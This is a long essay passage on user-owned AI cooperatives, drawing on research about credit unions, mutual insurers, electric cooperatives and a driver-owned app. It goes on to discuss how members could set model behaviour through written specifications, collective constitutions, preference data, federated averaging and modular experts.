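Members decide more than the price. Suppose nine hospitals share a chatbot and must choose how strict it should be, on a scale from 1 to 10. Four want a setting of 2, one wants 3 and four want 9. Each hospital's loss is the square of the distance between the setting it wants and the one it gets, so a large mismatch counts for much more than a small one.

| Decision | Setting | Total loss |
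|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 148 |
| Average of the nine preferences | 5.2 | about 104 |
| Vendor trying to keep the hospitals that want 2 | 2 | 197 |
| Vendor trying to keep the hospitals that want 9 | 9 | 232 |
| Two competing vendors, each with its own setting | 2 and 9 | 1 |

The majority choice of 3 suits five hospitals but serves the other four badly. A vendor could do worse. Hart and Moore show that an outside owner typically makes decisions to suit the marginal customer, who is close to leaving, and gives little weight to customers who will stay anyway. If the strict hospitals are locked in and the lenient ones are not, the vendor chooses 2.

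Competition again changes the ranking. With one vendor at 2 and another at 9, only the hospital that wants 3 has to compromise. Hart and Moore find that under perfect competition an outside owner achieves the best possible outcome and a cooperative typically doesn't. One reason is that the median member's wishes can differ from the average. Another is that members may use any cost advantage the cooperative has to shelter themselves from competition. The cooperative does best when all its members rank the options in the same order, because they then all vote for the best one.

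Pirrong (1999), in *A Theory of Financial Exchange Organization*, objects that members can bargain as well as vote. If the losses in the table were sums of money, moving from 3 to 5.2 would save the four strict hospitals about 86 and cost the other five about 42. The strict hospitals could compensate the rest and still come out ahead. The objection is fair, but hospitals would probably find it awkward to pay one another for a stricter chatbot. If the software allows each member its own setting, the loss disappears and nobody has to bargain over it. Members would still have to agree on some things, such as which base model to fine-tune.

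Pirrong's evidence on stock and futures exchanges also casts doubt on whether a real cooperative would be as generous as the one in the pricing example. Brokers owned these exchanges and used them to limit competition. The New York Stock Exchange had not changed its number of members since 1929, and exchanges almost universally enforced agreed commissions until governments stopped them. Banks that owned a good shared model might be equally reluctant to admit a rival.

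Members can also disagree about how good the AI model should be. *Firms, Nonprofits, and Cooperatives* (Herbst and Prüfer, 2016) models customers who differ in how much they value quality. Investor-owned firms provide the lowest quality and nonprofits the highest, with cooperatives in between. Higher quality may cost more than customers think it is worth. An investor-owned firm is usually the most efficient of the three when collective decision-making costs are high, but a cooperative or nonprofit increasingly does better as those costs fall. Stronger outside competition makes the firm relatively more efficient.

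### Raising the money

Even if members agree on everything, someone has to pay for the model before anyone can use it. Cook and Iliopoulos (1999), in *Beginning to Inform the Theory of the Cooperative Firm*, trace the difficulty of raising this money to vague property rights. In a traditional farm cooperative, anyone could join, each member had one vote, and nobody could sell a share for what it was worth.

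Open membership invites free riding. If nine hospitals pay doctors to write training examples and a tenth can join next year on the same terms, every hospital would rather wait and join later. Members who expect to leave cause what economists call the horizon problem. Suppose an improvement costs each member 10 and saves it 3 a year for five years. A member that stays for all five years saves 15, but one that plans to leave after two saves only 6 and will vote against the improvement. Fine-tuned models go out of date quickly, so this problem is probably milder for the model than for the data and tests behind it, which can stay useful for longer.

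The amount a member invests may also depend on how much it uses the service, which economists call the portfolio problem. A hospital that relies heavily on the model would then have to invest a lot, whether or not it could bear the financial risk.

Some farmers found ways round these problems. Their "new generation" cooperatives closed their membership, required members to invest up front in proportion to expected use, and let them sell their shares at a profit. Cook and Iliopoulos cite a survey of rural cooperatives founded in the Upper Midwest between 1988 and 1996, in which 98% had closed membership and 96% linked investment to use.

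Dakota Growers Pasta, founded in North Dakota in 1991, shows the problems these remedies can cause. Members paid $3.85 a share, and each share gave them the right and the duty to deliver a bushel of durum wheat a year. By the late 1990s, shares were selling for $7.50 to $11.50. Then wet weather spread a crop disease, and many members could not grow wheat of the required quality and had to pay for replacement wheat at the market price. *The Restructuring of Dakota Growers Pasta Company* (Boland and McKee, 2009) describes how the company also needed more capital than its members could supply, and how members who wanted to sell had trouble finding another farmer to buy. In 2002 the members voted to turn the company into an ordinary corporation. Eight years later the grain company Viterra agreed to buy it for $18.28 a common share, according to The Western Producer's *Viterra buys American durum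 mill, pasta plant* (2010).

An AI cooperative could copy this design by selling shares that commit each hospital to a set number of requests a year. That would raise money early and discourage free riding, but a hospital whose needs changed would be locked in to its cooperative, much as it could be to a vendor. Closed membership would also shut out small clinics that could not afford to join at the start.

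A cooperative could instead let members leave freely and refund their share of any remaining value. In the horizon example, the hospital that left after two years would get back 9, making the investment worthwhile. Olesen (2007) agrees that full refunds solve the horizon problem, but warns that a majority will set the refund to suit itself and then invest too much. Farm cooperatives as a group have also been short of capital. *A Review of the Empirical Literature on Farmer Cooperatives* (Grashuis and Su, 2019) covered 56 publications and reports many findings that both equity and long-term borrowing are limited.

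### Conditions a group of users could check

User ownership makes most sense when renting a model is expensive and owning one is cheap. Owning costs less when members are similar and use the model repeatedly. Renting costs more when users can't easily judge a model's quality or when vendors face little competition. A group of users can check all four conditions before it spends much money.

The organisations could find out how similar they are by each writing the behaviour specification they would choose on their own. Small credit unions with the same regulator might write nearly identical specifications, while a teaching hospital and a rural clinic probably would not. If the specifications fall into two groups, as in the voting example, two cooperatives may work better than one.

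Repeated use is easy to measure from a year of records. An organisation that sends requests every day will learn the model's faults and has a reason to attend meetings about them. An organisation that uses a model only for an annual report is better off renting one.

Testing for hidden quality takes more effort. The group could give experienced staff unlabelled answers from an expensive model and a cheap one. If the staff can reliably tell which is which, a contract with a quality guarantee may be enough. If they can't, but the differences show up months later in complaints or errors, the case for ownership is stronger.

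To test how competitive the market is, the group could ask several vendors for bids and try moving one department to a new model, counting the cost of safety tests and retraining. If the bids are close to the vendors' own costs and the move takes a week, a cooperative would have little to improve on.

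## Do member-owned firms treat their users better?

Member-owned banks, insurers and electricity suppliers have worked alongside investor-owned ones for generations, so economists can compare how the two treat their customers. Two things make the comparison difficult. Customers choose their provider, so a credit union may have few bad debts simply because careful borrowers join it. US credit unions also pay no federal income tax on their earnings, so they could offer better rates than banks even if ownership made no difference.

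### Loans and deposits

*Consumer Finance Outcomes of Banking with Credit Unions* (Shahidinejad, 2024) uses distance to address the first difficulty, in a study of about 2.3 million US mortgages from 2004 to 2017. People rarely buy a house because a credit union has a branch nearby, but those who live near one are more likely to borrow from it. For each mortgage, Shahidinejad calculated the share of surrounding branches that belonged to credit unions, giving closer branches more weight. Comparing borrowers with high and low shares comes close to assigning them to a lender at random.

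Borrowers whose choice depended on distance paid 29.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) less at a credit union than they would have at a small bank. Shahidinejad puts the saving at about 0.5% of the loan, or $1,500 on a $300,000 mortgage. He estimates a smaller gap of 10.7 basis points for borrowers in general. Car loans were 46 basis points cheaper at credit unions.

Credit unions also seem gentler with people who fall behind. They were more likely than banks to let late borrowers defer payments, and less likely to foreclose or send the debt to collectors. Three years after the loan, 0.7% of credit union mortgages were at least 90 days overdue, against 1.4% at small banks. Part of that difference probably comes from the borrowers, since the credit scores of people who chose credit unions were already improving faster before they borrowed.

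None of this evidence separates the effect of credit unions' tax exemption from the effect of having no shareholders. *Who Consumes the Credit Union Subsidies?* (DeYoung, Goddard and colleagues, 2019) tried to do so. The study estimated how much profit small banks could make from their deposits, loans and staff if they followed the best commercial practice, then applied the same estimates to credit unions and compared roughly a thousand matched pairs. Each year the credit unions gave up about 75 cents more potential profit per $100 of assets than their matched banks. The tax exemption made slightly more than half of this possible, and non-profit status accounted for the rest. Over 90% of the forgone profit went to members as higher interest on deposits, and borrowers got little.

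By this estimate, ownership would still benefit members without the exemption, but a little less than half as much. This matters for AI because a CUSO is a for-profit company and would not normally share its owners' exemption.

Researchers disagree about who benefits from credit unions' tax exemption. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, valued it at 50 basis points and estimated that at least 33 of them went into larger reserves and assets. Borrowers got about 6, higher labour costs absorbed up to 11, and depositors got little or nothing. That would fit Hansmann's worry about managers who retain earnings to make their own position safer. *A Comparison of Bank and Credit Union Pricing* (Swidler, 2009) compared credit unions with banks that pay no corporate income tax, and found that credit union members did better on almost every loan and deposit product. The comparison was not quite level,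 because the banks' shareholders had to pay the tax instead. The study's publisher, the Filene Research Institute, also serves credit unions. Shahidinejad's loan-by-loan data are the best of this evidence on loan rates.

Member-owned firms may benefit their members partly at other people's expense. *Non-Profits, Competition, and Risk Segmentation in Consumer Lending Markets* (Shahidinejad, Stillerman and van Rijn, 2025) examines car loans in places where large bank mergers had sharply reduced competition. Banks there raised their rates by about 8 basis points, while credit unions cut theirs by 16. Defaults then rose at the banks and fell at the credit unions, which suggests that safer borrowers had moved to the credit unions and left the banks with a riskier group. An AI cooperative could similarly look cheap if the organisations that joined were the easiest to serve.

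### Navy Federal's overdraft fees

A member-owned firm can offer good rates on average and still treat some members badly. In November 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Navy Federal, the largest US credit union, which serves the armed forces and their families, to pay more than $95 million over its overdraft fees. Navy Federal charged members a fee, usually $20, when their account showed enough money at the time of a purchase but had a negative balance when the purchase posted, sometimes days later. These surprise fees brought in an average of $44 million a year, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *CFPB Orders Navy Federal Credit Union to Pay More Than $95 Million*, and regulators had been warning lenders against them since 2015. Chairman Harper of the National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, called the practice unfair and deceptive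 in *Statement by Chairman Harper on CFPB's settlement with Navy Federal Credit Union* (2024).

The order lasted less than eight months. On 1 July 2025, under a new acting director, the bureau cancelled it and waived any failure to comply. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) gives no reason. Navy Federal no longer had to pay a $15 million fine or refund $80 million to the people it had charged. American Banker's *CFPB drops Navy Federal's $95 million overdraft settlement* reports that, according to two CFPB employees, Navy Federal had asked to be released, which would mean that a cooperative tried to get out of a duty to repay its own members.

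When the order came out, Navy Federal Credit Union defended overdrafts as a way to keep members away from payday lenders. It said that it had been refunding certain fees automatically since January 2023, and that members gain an average of $461 a year by banking with it. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), an advocacy group, calculated that Navy Federal still collected $335 million in overdraft fees in 2024. Per account, that was nearly twice as much as Wells Fargo and more than three times as much as Chase.

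Both sets of figures could be right. Fees from members who overdraw may fund better rates for members who don't, and if the second group is larger, it can outvote the first.

### Insurance claims

Insurance is more like AI than lending is in one respect, which is that customers can't judge the quality of what they bought until something goes wrong. Policyholders own a mutual insurer, while a stock insurer belongs to shareholders, who profit when it pays out less. But policyholders rarely monitor a mutual's managers, so economists had reason to expect poor service from both kinds of insurer.

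*Financial Intermediaries and Consumer Complaints* (Cheng, Qian and Reeb, 2016) uses complaints to state regulators about 1,224 stock insurers and 522 mutual insurers from 2005 to 2011. Nearly a third of the complaints were about delayed claims, and a fifth were about low settlement offers. Stock insurers drew 21–25% more complaints a year than similar mutuals. The published version, *The Ownership Complaint Gap* (2019), puts the gap at 21%.

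Customers' complaints against stock and mutual insurers succeeded equally often with regulators, which suggests that stock insurers don't simply attract people who like to complain. Cheng and colleagues also found that after a natural disaster, complaints rose equally for both kinds of insurer in the state that was hit. In the most important other states where the same insurers did business, complaints about stock insurers rose by 27.9%, with no similar rise for mutuals. The customers in those states had not changed and had suffered no disaster, so the stock insurers' service had probably got worse, possibly because they keep fewer claims staff and had to send them to the disaster area.

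The gap was wider in states with more competition between insurers. This goes against the usual argument, and Hart and Moore's model, that competition makes an outside owner serve customers well. Customers may be comparing insurers on premiums because they can't see how claims are handled. *The Effect of Ownership Structure on Insurance Company Litigation Strategy* (Kerr, 2005) adds a smaller piece of evidence, that mutuals were generally more likely to settle US federal lawsuits over insurance contracts before trial.

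It is reasonable to expect something similar from AI suppliers when customers cannot see the quality of a model. But an AI vendor has less incentive to shortchange its users, because giving a hospital a worse answer saves only a little computing power, whereas a stock insurer keeps every dollar it doesn't pay on a claim. Users may also care more about cost than about service. Stock insurers had over 70% of the US property and casualty market in 2009, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that both forms survive because stock insurers are more efficient and mutuals treat people better.

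### Electricity, and who votes

The evidence on electricity prices is weaker. *A Community Focus*, from the US electric cooperatives' trade association NRECA, describes a study that found their prices comparable to or lower than those of investor-owned utilities, even though cooperatives often serve sparsely populated areas where supply costs more. However, NRECA has an interest in that result. Jang's *Ownership Structure and Performances* used data on US utilities from 2001 to 2014 and found that cooperatives pay more to borrow and have little access to outside equity. Large investor-owned utilities benefited from their size, while the cooperatives' cost of supplying additional power rose substantially with output. AI development also needs a lot of capital and favors large organizations, so a cooperative model could have the same handicap.

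Electric cooperatives provide better evidence about democratic control. *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (Institute for Local Self-Reliance, 2016) used federal data from 2006 to 2011 and found that more than 70% of the cooperatives had turnout below 10% in board elections. Newer figures are available only for individual cooperatives, and they vary widely.

| Cooperative | Period | Turnout |
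|---|---|---|
| Jackson Energy, Kentucky | 2009 | Under 2% |
| Roanoke, North Carolina | 2006–2011 | 4% on average |
| Southern Maryland | 2025 | About 5%, if each connection counts as one voter |
| Farmer's, Iowa | 2006–2011 | 17% on average |
| La Plata, Colorado | 2025 | 25% |
| Kauai, Hawaii | 2006–2011 | 31% on average |

The Southern Maryland figure comes from the more than 8,300 votes and 170,000 connections that the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reported. Some members have several connections, so turnout among members was somewhat higher. La Plata credited its increase to online voting, according to The Durango Herald, but its candidates also disagreed about leaving the cooperative's power supplier, which gave people a reason to vote.

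Many members have no choice of candidates. Two candidates ran unopposed in Consolidated Cooperative's election for three trustee seats (*2025 Trustee Election Results*, 2025). In Kentucky, folk musician Randy Wilson became the first person in Jackson Energy's 71 years to challenge a sitting director. He lost 740 to 151. The cooperative had collected hundreds of proxy votes from absent members and given them to people at the meeting to cast as they chose. A Missouri cooperative regularly recorded turnout above 90%, perhaps because a board committee could vote on behalf of members who had once used a proxy and had not returned a ballot.

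Weak elections can leave managers with little supervision. The board of Choctaw Electric in Oklahoma raised members' bills and gave its chief executive $2.1 million. At Pedernales Electric in Texas, the manager stole hundreds of thousands of dollars with the board's complicity. It took newspapers, legislators and lawsuits to force the manager and board out. Members then elected reformers, who opened the meetings and records.

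The directors are also unrepresentative of the members. The Rural Blog's *Southern electric cooperatives lack diversity among their elected directors, critics say* (2016) reports a count by campaigners at 313 southern cooperatives, where 90% of directors were men and 95% were white. Southern Changes' *A Question of Power* describes a longer history of southern boards keeping poor Black members out.

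Members may still have influence when turnout is low. The chairman of the Kauai cooperative told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that more people vote when prices are high or an issue is contentious, and a board that knows this may behave better in quiet years. Wilson lost, but his campaign had some effect. Jackson Energy soon banned proxy votes and tried the scheme he had campaigned for, which lets members pay for energy-saving work through their bills.

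An AI cooperative of thirty hospitals might also have passive members, although they would be fewer and better informed than the tens of thousands of households in an electric cooperative. Meyer's *Can AI Counter Degeneration in Large Cooperatives?* reports early findings, from meetings at the start of the project, on five cooperatives in Austria and South Tyrol whose members are family businesses and self-employed people. Most of these members earn their main income through their cooperative, yet all five cooperatives struggle to get members to take part, and the boards make most of the decisions. One manager told Meyer that whatever the two most influential members want usually happens.

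Only one to five per cent of cooperative members worldwide vote, according to research cited by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. If turnout at credit unions is similar, most of their members get better rates without voting. The benefit probably comes more from having no shareholders to pay than from elections. An AI cooperative is therefore more likely to offer fair prices and no advertising than a model that behaves as its members want, because that requires somebody to find out what they want and act on it.

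### Why members sell

Cooperatives usually convert to investor ownership because they need capital, because their members no longer want the same things, or because the firm has become valuable and members want the money. The last motive can be strong. As DeYoung and colleagues explain, members who leave a credit union have no claim on the reserves it has built up. A conversion can turn such reserves into sellable shares.

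The Insurance Services Office (ISO) is the closest precedent for a shared AI model, because its main asset was its members' data. US property and casualty insurers set it up in 1971 as a non-profit association. An insurer that has seen only a few warehouse fires can't tell from its own records what to charge to insure one. ISO pooled the claims records of many insurers, calculated the expected losses for each type of risk and wrote standard policy wordings. A small insurer could then price cover it had rarely sold.

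Pooling also made it easier for insurers to act together against their customers. In 1988, a group of state attorneys general sued ISO and several insurers, alleging that they had conspired to narrow the standard liability policy. The case reached the Supreme Court, which let much of it go ahead in 1993. Policyholders had no vote in ISO, so they had to rely on antitrust law for protection.

ISO became a for-profit company in 1997, with insurers as its main shareholders, and expanded into other kinds of data and software. In 2009 its new parent company, Verisk, sold shares to the public for about $1.9 billion. All of that money went to existing shareholders, many of them insurers, so the sale didn't pay for new technology. The owners profited from the value that decades of shared records had created, and insurers that needed the data afterwards had to buy it from a company that answered to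 investors. Hospitals that had pooled years of corrections to a model's answers would also be tempted to sell. They could reduce that temptation by agreeing at the start that members may not keep the proceeds of a sale.

Other jointly owned networks also went public. Visa listed its shares in 2008, after Mastercard, and members of the New York Stock Exchange swapped their seats for cash and shares in a listed company in 2006.

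Customers may get worse rates after a member-owned credit union converts to a bank. CU Times (2006) reported a survey of 175 institutions by economists Russ Kashian and Jeff Heinrich. Credit unions paid 1.19% on money market accounts, converted credit unions paid 1.01%, and other banks paid 0.86%. A new car loan cost 5.17% at a credit union and 5.83% at a converted one. The converted institutions may have had worse rates before they changed, so the survey doesn't prove that conversion was the cause.

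### The Drivers Cooperative

All these firms are old, and most grew using simple technology. The Drivers Cooperative in New York, by contrast, tried to build a complicated app to compete with Uber and Lyft. *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) studied the cooperative through internal documents, months of observation and 16 interviews with founders, drivers and staff.

Hundreds of drivers received ownership certificates at the cooperative's public launch in 2021, and in 2022 it took in $6.1 million in revenue and completed 165,000 trips. It had raised $300,000 from foundations and $1.6 million through crowdfunding. But it spent $600,000 on its app in 2022 alone, and the app still could not handle shared rides. The app also lacked a tool to prove that drivers had finished a job, which allowed the brokers who supplied some of the work to withhold payment. By December 2023, according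 to one driver's message to colleagues, engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, about all the cooperative had left after paying its drivers.

The members and the engineers wanted different things. Drivers earned roughly $20–40 an hour and wanted to protect their pay, while a reasonably priced engineer in New York cost $150–200 an hour. Nine members of the operations and platform team signed a resignation letter in June 2022, a second letter followed in May 2023, and the co-founder who led the app's development left the board that October. The cooperative then stopped paying for the Google mapping service its app depended on. By the summer of 2024, its revenue had fallen by about 60%, fewer than 50 drivers worked for it full-time, and it was dispatching rides through another company's software.

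The drivers had paid for the app, but after the split the co-founder and some of the engineers kept control of its code. They fixed many of the bugs through a new company and supplied the app to driver cooperatives in Minneapolis and Colorado. The New York cooperative elected a new board in September 2024 and had reconnected with its app a year later.

Tortorici did his fieldwork during the crisis and doesn't claim the app alone caused it. Low margins, poor bylaws and inexperience also played a part. His slides for a 2026 talk, *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale?*, suggest the difficulties are common. He found 27 active cooperative platforms among 86 organisations that answered his survey, along with about 60 failures. Limited access to finance was the most serious problem.

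An AI cooperative would have some advantages over the drivers. It could start from an open-weight model that already works, and its members would be its customers, so it would not have to win customers from an established company as the drivers had to win riders from Uber. But it would still depend on engineers who earn more than most of its members' staff and may be the only people able to run the system. If the engineers' contracts don't give the cooperative the code, training data and fine-tuned parameters, it could lose its model even if no member voted to sell it.

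## How would members turn ownership into model behaviour?

Suppose three credit unions of very different sizes own an AI assistant that answers depositors' questions, and each has one vote. The two smaller ones propose that when a borrower is in trouble, the assistant must mention hardship relief, such as postponing a payment for someone who has lost work, before it offers a new loan. The largest credit union has a lending target to meet and votes against the rule, but it passes two to one.

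After the vote, staff still have to turn the rule into written instructions, training examples and tests, and then check that the assistant follows it with real borrowers. Somebody could weaken the rule at any of these steps, deliberately or not.

### Choosing a base model

Members should decide early whether they want AI for the job at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate decision for each use of a system. The credit unions might approve an assistant that explains fees but reject one that discusses loans.

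Members then need a base model. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (*Participatory AI*, 2025) doubt that any community process can overcome the cost of training one, and think participation has most effect on systems built on top of base models. In practice, technical staff would draw up a shortlist and the board would choose from it. The danger is that staff can rule out almost any model on technical grounds. Bachmann and colleagues suggest keeping every model that can do the task on the shortlist, or giving members a veto over models they find unacceptable.

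Members have a good reason to prefer a model whose training data are public, because the cooperative could then check whether the data contain its test questions. A model may do well on questions that were in its training data without having learned much. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a similar search through all 13 parts of the data published with OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers looked for passages of at least 40 words that matched documents the model was supposed never to have seen, and discarded 156 of those documents as a result. Such a search can still miss paraphrased matches. Many developers of open-weight models publish the parameters but not the data, so outsiders cannot run this search on their models.

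### Writing the rule

The credit unions don't have to write a behaviour specification from nothing. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put a version of the company's own specification in the public domain, so anyone may copy and adapt it. The credit unions' compliance officers could add their rule to it, and the board would approve the wording:

> If a person asks to borrow and says or implies they are struggling with an existing payment, explain the hardship relief their credit union offers before describing any new loan. Mention only relief in that credit union's current policy.

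The last sentence is there because the three credit unions offer different kinds of relief, and the assistant should look them up instead of guessing. Being this specific is worth the effort. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles made a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour.

Members may still disagree. The smallest credit union might want the assistant to mention relief to everyone who asks for a loan, because people often hide money trouble. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each rule as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined rule deliberately leaves a matter open, for instance where the law differs from place to place. A contested rule keeps a main wording and at least one minority wording in the document. The smallest credit union's wording could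 then apply to its own depositors.

A disagreement counts as contested only if it survives informed discussion, is held by a group and concerns values. Whether borrowers hide money trouble is partly a question of fact, so the credit unions should check their records before they list that disagreement as permanent. Beltoft and colleagues also want the same body to draft both wordings, because a majority could otherwise leave the minority's version badly written.

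They tested their process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. It held up when as many as 55% of the citizens were trying to insert harmful rules. But half the committee's seats belonged to developers, who were assumed to be honest, and a cooperative in a dispute with its engineers couldn't rely on that. The committee could consider only 20 items a round, and new proposals alone came to 20, so even when everyone was honest, 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds. Three credit unions would produce far fewer proposals, but a cooperative of several hundred would need a committee with enough time to read them.

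### What happened when the public wrote the rules

In the best-known early test of outsiders writing a specification, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training could not implement, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

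Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. The score for each statement was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 70% of the voters. If 98% of that group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 87% of all voters support it, but its score is 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59. If 87% of the larger group and 86% of the smaller one agree with a second statement, overall support is also about 87%, but the score is 0.75. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would qualify.

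*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens it, but a minority too small to form its own group gets no protection. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the process does not formally guarantee fairness. They recommend voting methods designed for electing committees, some of which guarantee each group a share of the result.

Huang and colleagues reworded the winning statements as instructions for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, or list of principles, with one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. In the training method, called Constitutional AI, a model revises its own answers to fit the principles, and an AI grader then uses the same principles to pick the better of two answers.

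The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution gave more weight to objectivity and to access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution, and they left each model to resolve conflicts between principles. The lack of a direct measure is the most important gap for the credit unions, because they need to know whether the assistant follows one particular rule. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how faithfully a model trained on a constitution follows it.

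Companies have since asked the public for advice without handing over decisions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's specification. OpenAI reviewed the differences internally and decided which changes to adopt, postpone or reject. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page constitution that describes "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that leading companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

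At this step, ownership mainly adds the ability to make votes binding. A cooperative's bylaws could require its staff to follow a member vote on the specification, whereas a vendor can disregard the results of a survey.

### Training on members' judgements

The cheapest way to apply the rule is to put it in the system prompt. But models don't reliably follow such instructions, as the experiments with sponsored flights showed, so the credit unions would probably fine-tune the model as well. For this they need pairs of answers. One pair responds to a borrower who writes that her employer has cut her hours, she can't make this month's car payment and she would like to borrow $1,000.

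| Answer to prefer | Answer to reject |
|---|---|
| "You may be able to move this month's car payment to the end of your loan. I can show you how to ask. If that isn't enough, I can also explain our personal loans." | "I can help you apply for a $1,000 personal loan today. If you have trouble with payments later, ask us about hardship relief." |

Both answers mention relief, so the pair teaches the model that the order matters. The model needs many such pairs in varied wording. It also needs pairs in which a borrower with no money trouble wants to buy a boat, or it may learn to bring up hardship with everyone.

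Experienced loan officers would probably write and judge these pairs, which gives them a lot of power over what the rule means in practice. If their bonuses depend on lending, they may prefer answers that mention relief briefly and move on to the loan. Borrowers who have used hardship relief could judge some of the pairs too. Bachmann and colleagues warn that fine-tuning often treats disagreement between judges as noise, when it may reflect a difference in values that members ought to settle.

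### Equal votes, unequal influence

Writing pairs is slow, so the credit unions might also train the model on a million past conversations about loans. If they can't pool these records, they could use federated learning, which drug companies and banks in the Swift payments network have tried. The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google with phones in mind. In each round, the coordinator averages the parameters that members send back, and the result becomes the starting point for the next round:

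*new shared model = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + (n₃/n) × w₃*

Here w₁ is the set of parameters that the first member sends back, n₁ is its number of records, and n is the total number of records for all members. A member with more records is therefore given more weight. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which staff at the largest credit union have rarely mentioned relief first, while staff at the other two usually have.

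| Credit union | Records | Weight in the average | Share of votes | Conversations that mention relief first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 800,000 | 0.80 | One third | 10% |
| Middle | 150,000 | 0.15 | One third | 90% |
| Smallest | 50,000 | 0.05 | One third | 90% |

The two smaller credit unions won the vote, but they have only a fifth of the weight. If the model reproduced the habits in the records, it would mention relief first about 26% of the time, or about 63% with equal weights. Both figures are rough, because averaging parameters is not the same as averaging behaviour. In neither case would the model come close to following the rule, so the members would do better to remove conversations that break it from the records before training. Someone would have to decide which conversations to remove, and the largest credit union would lose most of its records.

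Weighting by records is reasonable for many purposes, since more records usually mean more evidence. But it can under-represent small members, as *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) warns about hospitals. The members could choose another formula, such as the square root of the number of records, which gives weights of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) combines the number of records with a score for how well each participant has followed the rules, and leaves the balance between the two as a policy setting.

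Changing members' weights in the average may not help the member that the model serves worst. In an experiment in *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026), the more the averaging favoured participants with little data, the worse the model did for the worst-off participant, probably because the participants' data differed too much for one average to suit them all. *APPA* (2026) got better results by combining groups' preferences about answers and repeatedly giving more weight to whichever group the model was serving badly. This improved the worst-served group's results by up to 28% compared with plain averaging, though the models were small.

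Small members may gain from sharing a model even if they have little influence on it. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), based on interviews with people who run such projects, reports that participants with the least or poorest data stand to gain the most. It also reports that an "inner circle" makes the decisions in larger groups, typically the organisations with the most technical skill or money invested. *FL-APU* (2025) points out that the coordinator decides how training runs if nobody agrees on rules beforehand. The board should therefore vote on the weights and the data rather than leave them to whoever operates the server.

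Averaging works when all the copies start from the same model but can fail badly when they don't, so members can't each fine-tune a different base model and merge the results. The parameters that members send back can also reveal something about their records. McMahan and colleagues note that, with one simple kind of model, these parameters would reveal exactly which words a person had typed.

### Modules that members can take back

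Federated averaging mixes everyone's contributions together, so a member that leaves can't remove its own. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, describes a model that keeps them separate. The model uses a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each word fragment.

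Each data owner starts from the same public model. The owner copies the sub-networks that will become its expert, trains the copy on its own data and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Because all the experts are trained to work alongside the same public model, they can also work with one another. Each owner also produces a list of numbers describing its kind of text, which the router uses to match text to experts. Owners share their experts but not their documents. When an owner withdraws, the cooperative deletes that owner's expert and router entry.

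Shi and colleagues combined the public model with seven experts in subjects such as news, mathematics and computer code, using available data to stand in for private collections. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. They describe the average gain as 41%, although 52.4 is about 24% higher than 42.4. The combined model beat the best earlier method of merging separately trained models by 10.1%.

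Keeping the data separate reduced performance surprisingly little. In a smaller experiment with the public model and three experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much.

Withdrawal also worked as intended. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. An expert can still leak its training data while it is in use. The researchers gave models the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether the models could complete the text almost exactly. FlexOlmo did so for 0.7% of the documents, the mathematics expert's standalone equivalent for 1.6%, and a model not trained on them for 0.1%. Even 0.7% would be too much for patient records, and Shi and colleagues recommend adding a formal privacy method for sensitive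 data.

The three credit unions probably have too little data for this. Each FlexOlmo expert trained on 50 billion word fragments, while a million short conversations might contain a few hundred million. The design suits large hospitals, publishers or archives better. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), which extends the approach to fine-tuning, adds that every new expert makes the model bigger and more expensive to run, and that moving to a better base model means retraining every expert.

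### What fine-tuning leaves behind

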